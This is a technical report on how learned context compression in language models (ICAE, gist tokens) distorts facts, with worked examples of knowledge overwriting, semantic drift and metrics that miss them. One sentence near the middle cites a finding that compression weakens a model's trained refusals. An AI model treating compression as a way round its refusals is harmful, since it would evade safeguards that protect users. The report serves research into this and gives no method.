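# Faithfulness of compressed context in language models: how learned compression replaces facts and changes meaning

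## How language models compress their context, and what faithful means

Context compression techniques give a language model a long text in a shorter form. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that takes in text and produces more text piece by piece. When the input is long, one model can first turn it into a summary or a handful of learned vectors. Another model, often a copy of the first, then works from that shorter form without seeing the original. This saves computation and memory, but the shorter form can differ from the source, and the output can then contain errors while still reading smoothly. For example, a date may change, or the buyer in a sale may become the seller. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between an output and its source text, whether or not the source is true.

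### Why long inputs are costly

A tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can process at once. Windows have grown from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to one million and even ten million (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*).

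Long inputs take a lot of computation and memory, even when they fit in a model's context window. Most language models are transformers, in which each token "attends to" (draws on) the tokens before it. The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the input's length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many. To avoid repeating this work for every new token, the model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token in each layer. This key-value cache grows in proportion to the input's length. According to *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026), the cache for a hundred thousand tokens takes up more of the processor's memory than the model's weights.

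Long inputs also cause a problem that more hardware does not solve. Gou (2026) notes in *From Long Context to Selective Memory* that they mix relevant evidence with repetition and outdated material, and that models do not use all positions in the input equally well. A compressor that removed only the clutter might therefore improve answers as well as save money, but Gou also warns that too much compression breaks the chain of evidence.

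### Hard and soft compression

Hard compression turns a text into a shorter text. *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates two methods with a short passage on the solar system. Filtering deletes the words that carry little information, leaving "solar system, Earth third closest planet Sun." Paraphrasing rewrites the passage as fluent sentences, including "Earth is the third planet from the Sun, with water and known life." A person can read both versions and compare them with the original. The paraphrase omits the original's claim that Earth is the *only* known planet suitable for life.

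Hard compression produces ordinary text, so it also works with commercial models that accept only text. But according to *CompLLM* (2025), it usually shortens the input less and loses more accuracy than soft compression.

Soft compression turns the text into vectors instead. These are the same size as the vectors for ordinary tokens but don't correspond to any word in the vocabulary. Papers call them memory slots, gist tokens or soft prompts; this report uses "memory tokens". Soft compression can shorten text far more than hard compression can. In its most extreme setting, *FlexComp* (2026) replaces 510 source tokens with a single memory token. But nobody can look at such a vector and see whether a date is still there. Colaco and Lahjouji therefore class soft compression as opaque, and hard compression as lossy.

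*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) introduced the term "gist tokens". In otherwise ordinary training, the method inserts one or more copies of a new token between an instruction ("Translate French") and its input ("The cat"). It then alters the attention mask, the table that sets which tokens may attend to which, so that no token after the gist tokens can attend to the instruction. Whatever the instruction contributes to the answer must now pass through the gist tokens, so the model learns to compress the instruction into them.

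The method shortened prompts by up to 26 times, and one gist token did about as well as ten. On new instructions, ChatGPT as judge preferred the answers of a compressed LLaMA-7B model to those of an uncompressed control 49.7% of the time, where 50% means parity. On human-written instructions, the figure was 45.8%. These results are weak evidence about whether compression preserves facts, because the prompts averaged only 20 to 26 tokens and mostly named a task, and the judge chose the better answer without checking whether particular details had survived.

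### From source tokens to memory tokens

*In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu et al., 2023) extended soft compression from short instructions to whole passages. *When Less is More* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) uses essentially the same design, and its notation works for most systems of this type.

The design has two parts, a compressor and a decoder, both of them language models. A passage $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_L)$ of $L$ tokens enters the compressor with $M$ extra tokens attached to its end. These extra tokens have no meaning in any language; training sets their values. Since they come last, they can attend to the entire passage. The compressor's final-layer outputs at those $M$ positions become the memory tokens, and the system discards its outputs at all the other positions. In symbols,

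$$\mathbf{Z} = f_\theta(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \rho = \frac{L}{M},$$

where $f_\theta$ is the compressor with its weights $\theta$, $\mathbf{Z}$ is the set of $M$ memory tokens, and $\rho$ is the compression ratio. The decoder then receives $\mathbf{Z}$ where the passage would have stood, along with a question or a signal to restore the text. It has no access to the passage itself. In both systems the decoder is frozen, meaning that training leaves its weights alone, so the compressor has to produce vectors that an existing model can already use.

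Guo and colleagues work with passages of 256 tokens. The decoder gets 64 memory tokens at a ratio of 4x, 16 at 16x, and 4 at 64x. For a longer document, the system compresses each 256-token segment independently and then joins the resulting memory tokens. If a segment starts with "she" and the name is in the previous segment, the system compresses the pronoun without the name it refers to.

Training asks two things of the memory tokens, that the decoder can restore the passage from them and that it can predict the text that follows. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the sum of both:

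$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log P_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \mathbf{Z}) \;-\; \sum_{t=k+1}^{n} \log P_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \mathbf{Z}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the correct token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $P_\phi$ is the probability that the decoder, with its fixed weights $\phi$, assigns to the correct token. In this setup, the passage ends at position $k = 256$ and the continuation ends at $n = 512$. Each term is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls. In the second sum, the decoder receives the passage only as $\mathbf{Z}$. Ge and colleagues added this prediction task because restoration alone might generalise poorly to other uses.

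The loss gives a name or a number no more weight than a word like "the". Suppose the decoder is nearly certain of every token in a 256-token passage except one, a place name, to which it gives a probability of 1%. That token adds 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) to the total loss but only 0.018 to the average per token, so the average can be very low even when the decoder gets the name wrong.

Some error is unavoidable whenever the compressed form holds too little. Colaco and Lahjouji derive a floor for it from information theory:

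$$P_e \ge \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

$P_e$ is the probability of a wrong answer, $H(Y \mid Q)$ is the number of bits needed to settle the answer $Y$ to a question $Q$, $B$ is the number of bits in the compressed form, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. If there are 1,024 equally likely answers (10 bits) and the compressed form has 4 bits, the probability of a wrong answer is at least one half.

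Memory tokens have far more raw capacity than they need to store the text they replace. Four vectors of 4,096 numbers, a usual size for a decoder with eight billion weights, hold about 262,000 bits at 16 bits per number, while 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 need fewer than 4,400. Replacing 256 tokens with four vectors is called 64x compression because the ratio counts positions rather than bits. The limit at 64x is therefore how much of the passage the compressor learns to encode in a form that the decoder can use, rather than raw capacity.

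### Faithful, unfaithful and false

*Averaging Bias* (2026) counts a summary sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. The wording can differ. An invented source sentence about two villages, Arle and Brook, can illustrate what goes wrong: "On Monday, Arle sold its yellow fire engine to Brook."

| Output | What happened to the source | Name |
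|---|---|---|
| Brook bought Arle's yellow fire engine on Monday. | New wording, same facts | Faithful paraphrase |
| On Monday, Arle sold its red fire engine to Brook. | The usual colour replaces the stated one | Knowledge overwriting |
| On Monday, Brook sold its yellow fire engine to Arle. | Seller and buyer change places | Semantic drift |
| Arle sold its yellow fire engine to Brook. | The day is missing and nothing false replaces it | Omission |
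| On Monday, Arle sold its yellow fire engine to Brook for £12,000. | A price appears that the source never gave | Fabricated addition |

The terms "knowledge overwriting" and "semantic drift" come from Guo and colleagues. Overwriting requires a knowledge conflict, which is a clash between the input and the model's parametric knowledge (what training has stored in its weights). Fire engines are mostly red, so "red" is the likelier word between "its" and "fire engine". Drift can occur without one of these conflicts. Nothing in the model's training makes either village the likelier seller, yet compression keeps the words and loses the relation between them.

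Omission is the mildest of these failures. The rule from *Averaging Bias* does not count it as an error, because every claim that remains has support. Leaving out "on Monday" only makes the sentence less informative, but omission becomes drift when a sentence loses a "not" or an "except" and so states something different.

Many writers would call most of this hallucination, though usage is not settled. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) both divide hallucination into output that conflicts with the world (factuality) and output that conflicts with the input (faithfulness). By that definition, the red fire engine is a faithfulness hallucination. Guo and colleagues keep the word for content that lacks support in the evidence or conflicts with external truth, such as the invented price. They treat compression as a transmission problem, in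 which a message passes through a narrow channel and comes out altered. Their narrower usage is practical because a model that contradicts the full text it was given has misused its evidence, whereas a decoder that works from a compressor's memory tokens may use them correctly and still contradict the source, because the error is already in the tokens.

Factual errors concern the world, not the source. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) formally defines separate criteria for faithfulness and factuality. An answer fails the faithfulness criterion if it contains any claim that the reference text does not entail. It fails the factual criterion if a claim contradicts the reference, or is checkable and false. If Brook did pay £12,000, the added price fails the faithfulness criterion but passes the factual one.

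Faithfulness is hard to define when the source itself is wrong. Suppose the clerk wrote "yellow" by mistake and the fire engine was in fact red. A compression that keeps "yellow" is then faithful but false. Changing the color to "red" would make it true but unfaithful, and would count as an error even under the factual criterion just described, which treats the reference as correct. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) avoids the problem by assuming that the document and the world never contradict each other. Guo and colleagues count the substitution as a failure even when the new content is true.

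Their rule is the right one for a compressor. Someone who only wants to know the colour of the fire engine may well be better off with the correction, but an auditor looking for mistakes in the clerk's records, or a lawyer establishing what a contract says, needs the original wording. The decoder also cannot check the engine's actual colour, so the process that changes a wrong "yellow" to "red" can also change a correct one. A correction is useful when the original wording appears beside it, because otherwise the reader has no evidence that the original said anything different.

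### What the usual scores measure

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures the shares of an output's single words and runs of two, three and four words that also occur in a reference text. It averages the four shares and penalises outputs that are too short. A score of 1 means a complete match.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares texts by matching similar words instead of requiring identical ones. A language model gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding text. The metric then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities in both directions. "Imported cars" can therefore match "foreign cars".

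Exact match usually applies to short answers. *SQuAD* (2016), a widely used reading test, defines it as the percentage of answers identical to an accepted answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. Ge and colleagues use the same name for the share of a text that the decoder restores before its first mistake. For example, a 512-token text with its first error at token 257 scores 0.5.

If the fire engine example is part of a 256-word passage, changing "yellow" to "red" leaves 255 of the 256 individual words matching, along with 253 of 255 pairs, 251 of 254 triples and 249 of 253 runs of four. The BLEU score is 0.99. If the two villages are swapped instead, every individual word still matches and BLEU is 0.98. The faithful paraphrase from the table scores lower than both false versions, at about 0.96 in the same passage.

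BERTScore is more lenient with paraphrase, but it too can miss changes in meaning, because words with opposite meanings occur in similar surroundings and so have similar vectors. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) tested translations of emotional text and found an average BERTScore of 0.85 for sentences in which one wrong word seriously distorted the message. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found that BERTScore did not penalise changed numbers, dates and pronouns.

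A direct question is much harder to pass by accident. If a decoder is asked for the colour of the fire engine and wrongly answers "red", it scores zero on exact match, however good the rest of its text is. Guo and colleagues find that overlap scores and accuracy on such questions can move in opposite directions. Exact match tends to be too strict. People who took the *SQuAD* test scored only 77.0%, mostly because they included or left out an inessential phrase. Direct questions also test only the facts that someone thought to ask about.

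## The In-context Autoencoder: near-perfect on ordinary text, lost on random text

The In-context Autoencoder (ICAE) is an early soft compressor that restores ordinary passages almost word for word but fails on random text. Ge and colleagues built it at Microsoft in 2023 and noticed that it sometimes dropped or replaced words. They called this "an interesting behavior" and likened it to human memory. Their published example also contains worse errors, which they did not discuss. Researchers still use ICAE as a baseline. *SeDeM* (2026) rebuilt it on newer models, again with 128 memory tokens for 512 tokens of text.

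### Design and restoration scores

ICAE's frozen decoder is Meta's Llama. The compressor is the same model plus a LoRA adapter, a set of small weight matrices that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. The additions are about 1% of the model's weights. By default, the compressor turns a passage of up to 512 tokens into 128 memory tokens, which is 4x compression for a 512-token passage.

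Ge and colleagues first trained the compressor to restore and continue passages from the Pile, a large text collection. They then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 240,000 examples, each containing a passage, a prompt about it and an answer. GPT-4 wrote the prompts and answers.

After the first stage, the seven-billion-weight (7B) version restored passages of up to 300 tokens almost perfectly. Scores began to fall beyond 400 tokens. At 500 tokens, the median BLEU was still above 0.98, but the median exact match, here the share of the passage restored before the first mistake, was close to 0.6, so the first mistake in a typical passage came about 300 tokens in. With 64 or 32 memory tokens, the model restored long passages much less accurately.

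The memory tokens were less useful than the original text, even when the text could be restored from them almost perfectly. In one comparison, Llama-2-7b-chat answered prompts from either 128 memory tokens or the full passage, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Answers from the memory tokens lost 45.4% of the time, won 19.6%, and tied the rest. Some of that gap may be due to style, since GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers and the fine-tuned ICAE writes short ones.

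### Errors in the published restoration

The example is the abstract of a machine-learning paper, ten sentences and just over 200 words long. The abstract argues that in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, works like fine-tuning. ICAE restored three of the ten sentences exactly. The other seven contain these errors:

| Source | Restoration | Kind of error |
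|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained language models | Large pretrained models | Omission |
| explains language models as meta-optimizers | explains how language models as meta-optimizers | Broken grammar |
| gradient descent based optimization | gradient descent based on optimization | Changed meaning |
| supports our understanding | supports our findings | Loose paraphrase |
| The results prove | The experimental evidence proves | Harmless paraphrase |
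| behaves similarly to explicit finetuning at the prediction level | behaves like us to the same extent. Prediction at the explicit finetuning level | Changed meaning |
| momentum-based gradient descent algorithm | gradient descent-based momentum gradient algorithm | Changed meaning |
| performance over vanilla attention | performance against vanilla attention | Harmless paraphrase |
| supports our understanding again | supports us again | Omission |
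| utilize our understanding | use our understanding | Harmless paraphrase |
| future model designing | future modeling tasks | Changed meaning, slightly |

Ge and colleagues discuss only the missing "language" and the change to "experimental evidence", which are among the mildest errors. The change to "experimental evidence" occurs in the sentence that states the abstract's main result, and the rest of that sentence is the worst failure in the passage. The source's claim that in-context learning behaves like fine-tuning becomes, in the restoration, a claim that it behaves "like us". The words "explicit finetuning" are still there, but they now refer to a level at which prediction takes place.

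The extra "on" in "based on optimization" is a smaller error, but it also changes the meaning, so both errors are semantic drift. The source describes optimisation that relies on gradient descent (a method of improving a model in small steps), while the restored text describes gradient descent that relies on optimisation. The model may have added "on" because it so often follows "based".

Seven of the eleven errors fall in the last three sentences, which make up a third of the text. *Context Cascade Compression* (2025) reports that a later compressor's errors also cluster towards the end of a passage.

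### The random-text test

Ge and colleagues also compressed three kinds of 512-token text into 128 memory tokens. The BLEU scores here run from 0 to 100.

| Text | Loss per token | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| Patterned random | 1.63 | 3.5 |
| Completely random | 4.55 | 0.2 |

The researchers made the patterned text from ordinary text by adding 1 to each token's number in the model's vocabulary, which replaced every token with the next one in the list. The result reads as nonsense, but subtracting 1 recovers the original, so the patterned text holds essentially no more information than the ordinary text. ICAE still failed on it, because its training had prepared it only for normal sequences of words.

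Completely random text does hold more information, and a short calculation shows whether storage was the problem. Llama's original vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, according to *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023). If every token is equally likely, each one carries

$$\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 15 \text{ bits}.$$

Ordinary text carries far less, because the words before a token narrow down what it can be. Perplexity measures how much uncertainty remains. A perplexity of 9 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Ge and colleagues measured 9.01 for Llama-7b when it continued a 512-token passage, which gives

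$$\log_2 9.01 \approx 3.2 \text{ bits}.$$

Over 512 tokens, that comes to about 7,700 bits for random text and 1,600 for ordinary text. The figure for ordinary text is slightly low because the first tokens have little context before them and are harder to predict.

Each vector in the 7B model consists of 4,096 numbers (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, list the sizes), and ICAE uses 16 bits per number. The raw size of the memory tokens is therefore

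$$128 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 \approx 8.4 \text{ million bits},$$

or more than a thousand times what the random text needs. The limit lies in the code that the compressor learned, not in storage.

The loss also shows that BLEU exaggerates the failure. A loss of 4.55 means the decoder gave the correct random token a typical probability of about 1%, against 0.003% for a blind guess. If the test drew its tokens evenly from the vocabulary, the memory tokens supplied at least 8.4 of the 15 bits needed per token, or about 4,300 bits per passage. That is more than it takes to specify an entire ordinary passage, but too little to specify 512 random tokens, so the decoder got hardly any of them right.

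### Better codes exist but are hard to learn

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, removed the compressor. They started with a random vector, measured how badly a frozen language model restored a given text from it, and adjusted the vector to reduce the error, for up to 5,000 steps. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector of 4,096 numbers was enough to restore 1,568 tokens from a book, or 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, with at least 99% of tokens correct. The ceiling in bits was nearly the same for both kinds of text, averaging about 4,900 for books and 4,500 for random words. One tuned vector carried roughly as much information about random text as ICAE's 128 memory tokens did, although the models and the random texts differed.

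A frozen decoder can therefore produce random text when it receives the right vector. Finding that vector is difficult, and took 10 to 20 minutes per text for the larger models and longer passages. *CoRoVA* (2025) describes an attempt to train a network to predict such vectors directly, but the network failed to generalise beyond the examples it had memorised. Several very different vectors could produce the same text, and a small change to one vector often produced a completely different text.

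ICAE may struggle partly because it compresses in a single pass, without checking the result. *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov et al., 2026) tested this with small models that had to store 96 arbitrary pairs of short codes in eight vectors. When the model wrote the vectors in one pass, it later recalled 12.9% of the codes. Five rounds of correction, each based on the model's error in reconstructing the input, raised recall to 88.4%. Correction also raised accuracy on short answers from single Wikipedia sentences, from 42.6% to 54.9%, but it brought no such gain on a set of simple story questions.

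### The comparison with human memory

Ge and colleagues conclude from the restoration errors and the random-text test that a language model memorises in a way "highly similar to humans". Psychology offers some support. According to research cited in *Can People Intentionally and Selectively Forget Prose Material?*, people may recall about 10 words from a list of 40, but about 100 from a meaningful 200-word text, mostly not verbatim. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* discusses one explanation, that people store the gist of a sentence and later rebuild the wording from it.

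If ICAE worked like this, its errors should mostly change the wording and preserve the gist. In *Hungarian Structural Focus*, a study of sentence memory, the gist of "Mike put a plate in the cupboard" is the relation between Mike and the plate, which people remember longer than the exact form of the sentence. ICAE's worst errors kept the phrases "explicit finetuning" and "gradient descent" but changed the relations around them.

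Human recall may also depend less on expectation. *Prioritizing meaning* reports an experiment in which people remembered sentences with an unexpected last word about as well as sentences with the expected one. The unexpected words were still plausible, so the experiment is more relevant to surprising facts than to random text.

The random-text test cannot show whether the compressor resembles human memory, because any compressor trained only on ordinary text would learn a code suited to ordinary text. Some compressors can also handle unusual text. The one in *Context Cascade Compression* restored an English paragraph with random characters mixed in and a Chinese paragraph with its structure scrambled, both without error. These are only two examples, and both consist largely of real words.

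### Rare facts in ordinary prose

Although ICAE fails on random text, it can still preserve surprising facts in ordinary text. Ordinary text contains names, dates and figures that nobody could predict, and ICAE could not reach a BLEU score of 99.3 if it regularly lost them. A single unpredictable token adds perhaps 15 bits to a passage that already needs 1,600. Random text is harder because no token can be predicted from its context.

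However, the high score does not guarantee that a particular fact survives. A 512-token passage can score 99.3 BLEU with one or two isolated wrong words, and its loss can average 0.01 per token even if the decoder gave one correct token a probability of only 0.6%. Any of these could be a name or a figure.

One of ICAE's published answers has errors of this kind. The passage reports that Red Hat, a software company IBM had bought, was going to acquire a firm called NooBaa. Asked about a Red Hat executive, the fine-tuned ICAE wrote that he welcomed a team from "NoaBaa" as part of "the IBM acquisition". The answer changes one letter of the rare name and attributes the team's arrival to the wrong acquisition. GPT-4, as judge, called the description accurate.

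Gelvan, Slinko and colleagues (2026), in *On Problems of Implicit Context Compression for Software Engineering Agents*, found similar errors after they rebuilt ICAE on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Some restorations altered web addresses and file paths. One added an extra "agent" to the path of an address whose site name already contained the word. The researchers did not measure how often such errors occur. On short factual questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, their ICAE gave 67% exact answers, compared with 70% for a fine-tuned model that read the full text, so most of the facts asked about evidently survived. But the paragraphs were short, and the effective compression was only 1.46x.

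The same system did badly as a software agent, a program that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. It solved 7 of 500 programming tasks, compared with 19 for the original model without compression or fine-tuning, even though its actions resembled an expert's more closely (a BLEU score of 0.51 against 0.48). One likely cause of the poor result is that the compressed text is restored inexactly, while the editing tool accepts a replacement only if the agent quotes the existing line exactly. Gelvan and colleagues suggest that training also contributed, because it rewarded the compressor only for keeping information useful in the next step, not information needed later.

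Compression can also change how a model behaves. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) found that compressors of this general type weaken a model's trained refusals even when they restore the text accurately.

### Would stronger models compress better?

Ge and colleagues expected stronger language models to allow higher compression ratios. A model that predicts text well, they reasoned, has less left to memorise. They compared three versions of Llama on 512-token passages with 128 memory tokens:

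| Model | BLEU | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7b | 99.1 | 0.017 |
| Llama-2-7b | 99.5 | 0.009 |
| Llama-2-13b | 99.8 | 0.004 |

The trend fits their expectation, but the evidence is weak. The two 7B models differ in generation, so only the last step, to the larger model, tests the effect of size. That step adds 0.3 points to a score already close to its maximum. All three results are at 4x compression, so higher ratios are untested. The compressor and the decoder also grew together, so the gain could come from either.

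A more adaptable compressor seems to help. *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested ICAE, trained without the restoration task, on long prompts full of worked examples. ICAE did worse than keeping the few examples that fit in the same space, but it improved when more of the compressor's weights were trainable.

The argument from prediction also has a weakness, because better prediction reduces what a compressor must store only where the source matches the model's predictions. Where it differs, the compressor still has to store the difference. Guo and colleagues later found that beyond a certain size, larger compressors preserve the source less faithfully.

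## Gist tokens: unexpected details are lost first

ICAE's published errors show that a compressor can damage a rare fact, but not whether unusual facts are at greater risk than ordinary ones. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, tested this. They inserted one odd sentence into a set of documents, compressed everything into memory tokens, which they call gist tokens, and asked the model about the sentence. At 8x compression, the model answered correctly 50.7% of the time when the sentence was about the documents' main subject, but only 35.8% when it was about an unrelated person called Mr. Tree.

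### Where gist tokens go and what they store

The model splits a long text into segments of 2,048 tokens. It reads the first segment together with that segment's gist tokens, then keeps only what it stored at the gist tokens. It reads the second segment with this memory placed before it, adds that segment's gist tokens to the memory, and repeats the process for each later segment. At 4x compression, each segment leaves 512 gist tokens. A single model does both the compressing and the decoding, whereas ICAE has a separate compressor and a frozen decoder. Deng and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on another three billion tokens of general text.

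The study compared two ways of storing the memory. One keeps the hidden states, the vectors that the model's last layer produces at the gist tokens, and feeds them back in like ordinary input. The other keeps the gist tokens' keys and values from every layer, which gives the memory far more capacity.

The position of the gist tokens can also vary. For a segment of four tokens at 2x, the two options are

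$$x_1\,x_2\,x_3\,x_4\,g_1\,g_2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_1\,x_2\,g_1\,x_3\,x_4\,g_2.$$

In the first layout, both gist tokens can attend to the whole segment. In the second, $g_1$ comes before $x_3$ and $x_4$, so of the segment's tokens it can attend only to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Deng and colleagues did not combine hidden states with the spread-out layout, because the model would have to process each segment in too many steps.

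The position of the gist tokens mattered far more than whether they were stored as hidden states or as keys and values. Across seven kinds of long-text task at 4x compression, the average score was 29.3 for hidden states at the end of the segment, 30.9 for keys and values at the end, and 46.2 for keys and values spread through it. The original model scored 55.6 with the full text. Adding more gist tokens at the end also helped little. With keys and values, the score rose only from 28.5 at 32x to 30.9 at 4x, which uses eight times as many gist tokens.

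Petrov, Sandler and colleagues found in *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) that this layout fails even at 1x, where there are as many gist tokens as source tokens and the model only has to copy. On two of their six datasets, it did little better than a model that never saw the text. To copy, each gist token must attend sharply to one position, but as a text gets longer, the attention scores of different positions move closer together, so attention spreads over many tokens. Petrov and colleagues placed the gist tokens throughout the text, restricted each to a nearby stretch, and made two smaller changes. In a reading test at 2x, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 16.6%, compared with 12.2% for a model with the full text.

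Ye, Yan and colleagues (*Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, 2026) found a related problem in ICAE, which also puts its memory tokens at the end. Many of these tokens attend to the same parts of the passage and leave other parts thinly covered. An odd remark there would be easy to lose, although Ye and colleagues did not test this. They also trained simple compressors on the hidden states of one layer at a time, and the compressor trained on the last layer gave the worst answers. That may help explain why keys and values from every layer work slightly better than the last layer's hidden states.

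### Small losses on questions, large losses on exact recall

The best design, with keys and values spread through the segment, lost little on some tasks and most of its accuracy on others:

| Task | Full text | 4x | 8x | 16x | 32x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about retrieved documents | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 55.4 | 53.1 |
| Questions about one long document | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 37.6 |
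| Classification from many examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 49.3 | 36.4 |
| Summaries | 23.8 | 21.0 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| Synthetic recall | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 | 11.9 |

In synthetic recall, a model must retrieve an arbitrary value, such as a random code, from a long input. A model with the same training but no compression still scored 91.0, so the extra training does not explain the drop.

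Deng and colleagues (2024) called the question-answering results "near-lossless" in the preprint and changed this to "only slight performance loss" in the published version. Even the revised wording may overstate how well the documents survive compression. At 4x, the design with hidden states at the end scored 49.9 on questions about retrieved documents but only 11.2 on synthetic recall, so a model can answer about half of these questions while recalling very few arbitrary details. Some answers may come from knowledge the model learned in training, since the questions include general-knowledge sets such as TriviaQA. Deng and colleagues don't report a score for a model without the documents, which would show how many answers do. Synthetic recall is a better test of whether the model uses its context, because it can't have learned a random code beforehand.

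Perplexity shows even less of the damage. On mathematical texts, the best design at 4x compression had a perplexity only 0.1 higher than the model with full text. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, explain that perplexity is misleading here because it averages over all tokens, and most tokens are about as easy to predict from the last few words as from the whole document. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens depended strongly on the distant text, so the rest dominated the average.

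The size of the loss depends on the model. Synthetic recall at 4x fell from 81.8 to 15.5 with Qwen2-7B, and from 89.1 to 48.8 with Llama-3.2-3B. The 3B Llama recalled more than the 8B one, which gives little support to Deng and colleagues' suggestion that models much larger than 8B may lose less. Gist tokens still did better than four methods that delete entries from the key-value cache, which scored between 5.3 and 22.8 on synthetic recall at 4x.

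### How much text one gist token holds

To find out whether the details were still in the memory, Deng and colleagues trained a separate decoder to restore the source tokens from each gist token. At 4x compression, it had to produce four tokens from one. They tested a strong decoder with eight billion weights and a weak one with a single transformer layer, both on books.

| Ratio | Weak decoder | Strong decoder | Tokens restored per gist token (strong) |
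|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 53.9% | 77.3% | 3.1 |
| 8x | 19.2% | 39.9% | 3.2 |
| 16x | 9.6% | 19.3% | 3.1 |
| 32x | 5.1% | 10.0% | 3.2 |

The last column multiplies the strong decoder's accuracy by the number of source tokens each gist token covers. The decoder recovers about three source tokens per gist token at every ratio, whether the gist token covers four or 32. As with ICAE, this limit does not come from raw storage capacity.

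The probe probably underestimates how much information the gist tokens collectively hold. It examines each gist token alone, but a gist token can attend to text before its own stretch, so later gist tokens may also hold details from that text. The probe was also trained for only 2,000 steps. ICAE restored ordinary text almost perfectly at 4x compression, but its decoder read all the memory tokens together and it was trained to restore text, whereas Deng and colleagues trained their model only to predict the next token.

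### Segment boundaries and long codes

Deng and colleagues describe three failure patterns, the first of which they call "lost by the boundary". At the start of each new segment, the model has almost no uncompressed text and must rely on gist tokens. Perplexity was highest there and fell as the segment filled up. The model with full text did not show this pattern.

The effect on answers was large. The researchers cut prompts to their last 1,024, 2,048, 3,072 or more tokens, so the model started its answer either in the middle of a segment or at a boundary. On school mathematics problems, it scored 49.8% with 1,024 tokens of context but 31.9% with 2,048. The longer prompt contained more worked examples, but it filled the segment exactly, so the whole prompt, including the question, was already compressed when the model began its answer. With 3,072 tokens, the score was back at 49.1%.

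In the pattern "lost along the way", the model starts to copy something correctly and then goes wrong. When tested on random 32-digit codes, the compressed model got the first eight digits right in 77.3% of cases, the first 16 in 52.5% and all 32 in 38.2%. About a third of the codes that began with eight correct digits went wrong in the next eight. Three uncompressed models got the first eight digits right in 82.6%, 97.5% and 100% of cases, and in those cases they copied the rest of the code correctly too.

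A compressed code is spread across several gist tokens, and the model has to restore it piece by piece. If the model gets the beginning right but later digits wrong, the error is hard to notice because the result looks like a correct code.

### The Mr. Tree experiment

To test the third pattern, "lost if surprise", Deng and colleagues used PopQA, a set of questions that each come with documents mostly about one subject. In their example, the subject is John Peter Jukes, an English Catholic bishop. They took the document that contains the answer to the original question and inserted a sentence saying either that "John Peter Jukes's special food is beef burger" or that this was Mr. Tree's special food. Other versions used an eight-digit "special number" instead of a food. The model compressed the inserted sentence before answering a question about it.

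| Inserted fact | Subject | 4x | 8x | 16x | 32x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Main subject | 89.8% | 50.7% | 26.0% | 19.6% |
| Food | Mr. Tree | 89.6% | 35.8% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Number | Main subject | 84.5% | 69.2% | 26.3% | 17.2% |
| Number | Mr. Tree | 84.4% | 59.0% | 20.9% | 16.6% |

At 4x, the subject made no difference, so questions about Mr. Tree are not harder in themselves. The gap appeared at 8x, when space became short, and nearly disappeared at 32x, when the model lost most facts of either kind. If the test used about 1,000 examples, the maximum for the study's long-text datasets, chance could explain the 2.8-point gap for foods at 32x but not the 14.9-point gap at 8x.

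The conditions differ only in the subject of the inserted sentence, so "surprise" is a loose name for what the experiment varied. Every inserted sentence is odd, since biographies of bishops do not usually mention a special number. At 8x compression, the model recalled eight-digit numbers more often than foods such as "beef burger", even though the numbers are much harder to predict. The result therefore supports the narrower claim that details about an off-topic subject are lost first. It does not show that the least predictable words are always lost first.

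One explanation is that the sentence about Mr. Tree takes more space to store because it is less likely. The name Jukes appears throughout the documents and is in the memory anyway, so the compressor only has to add the food. For Mr. Tree, it has to store both the name and the food. Training may add to the effect, because next-token prediction rewards storing what later text will mention, and later text is more likely to return to the main subject than to a stranger.

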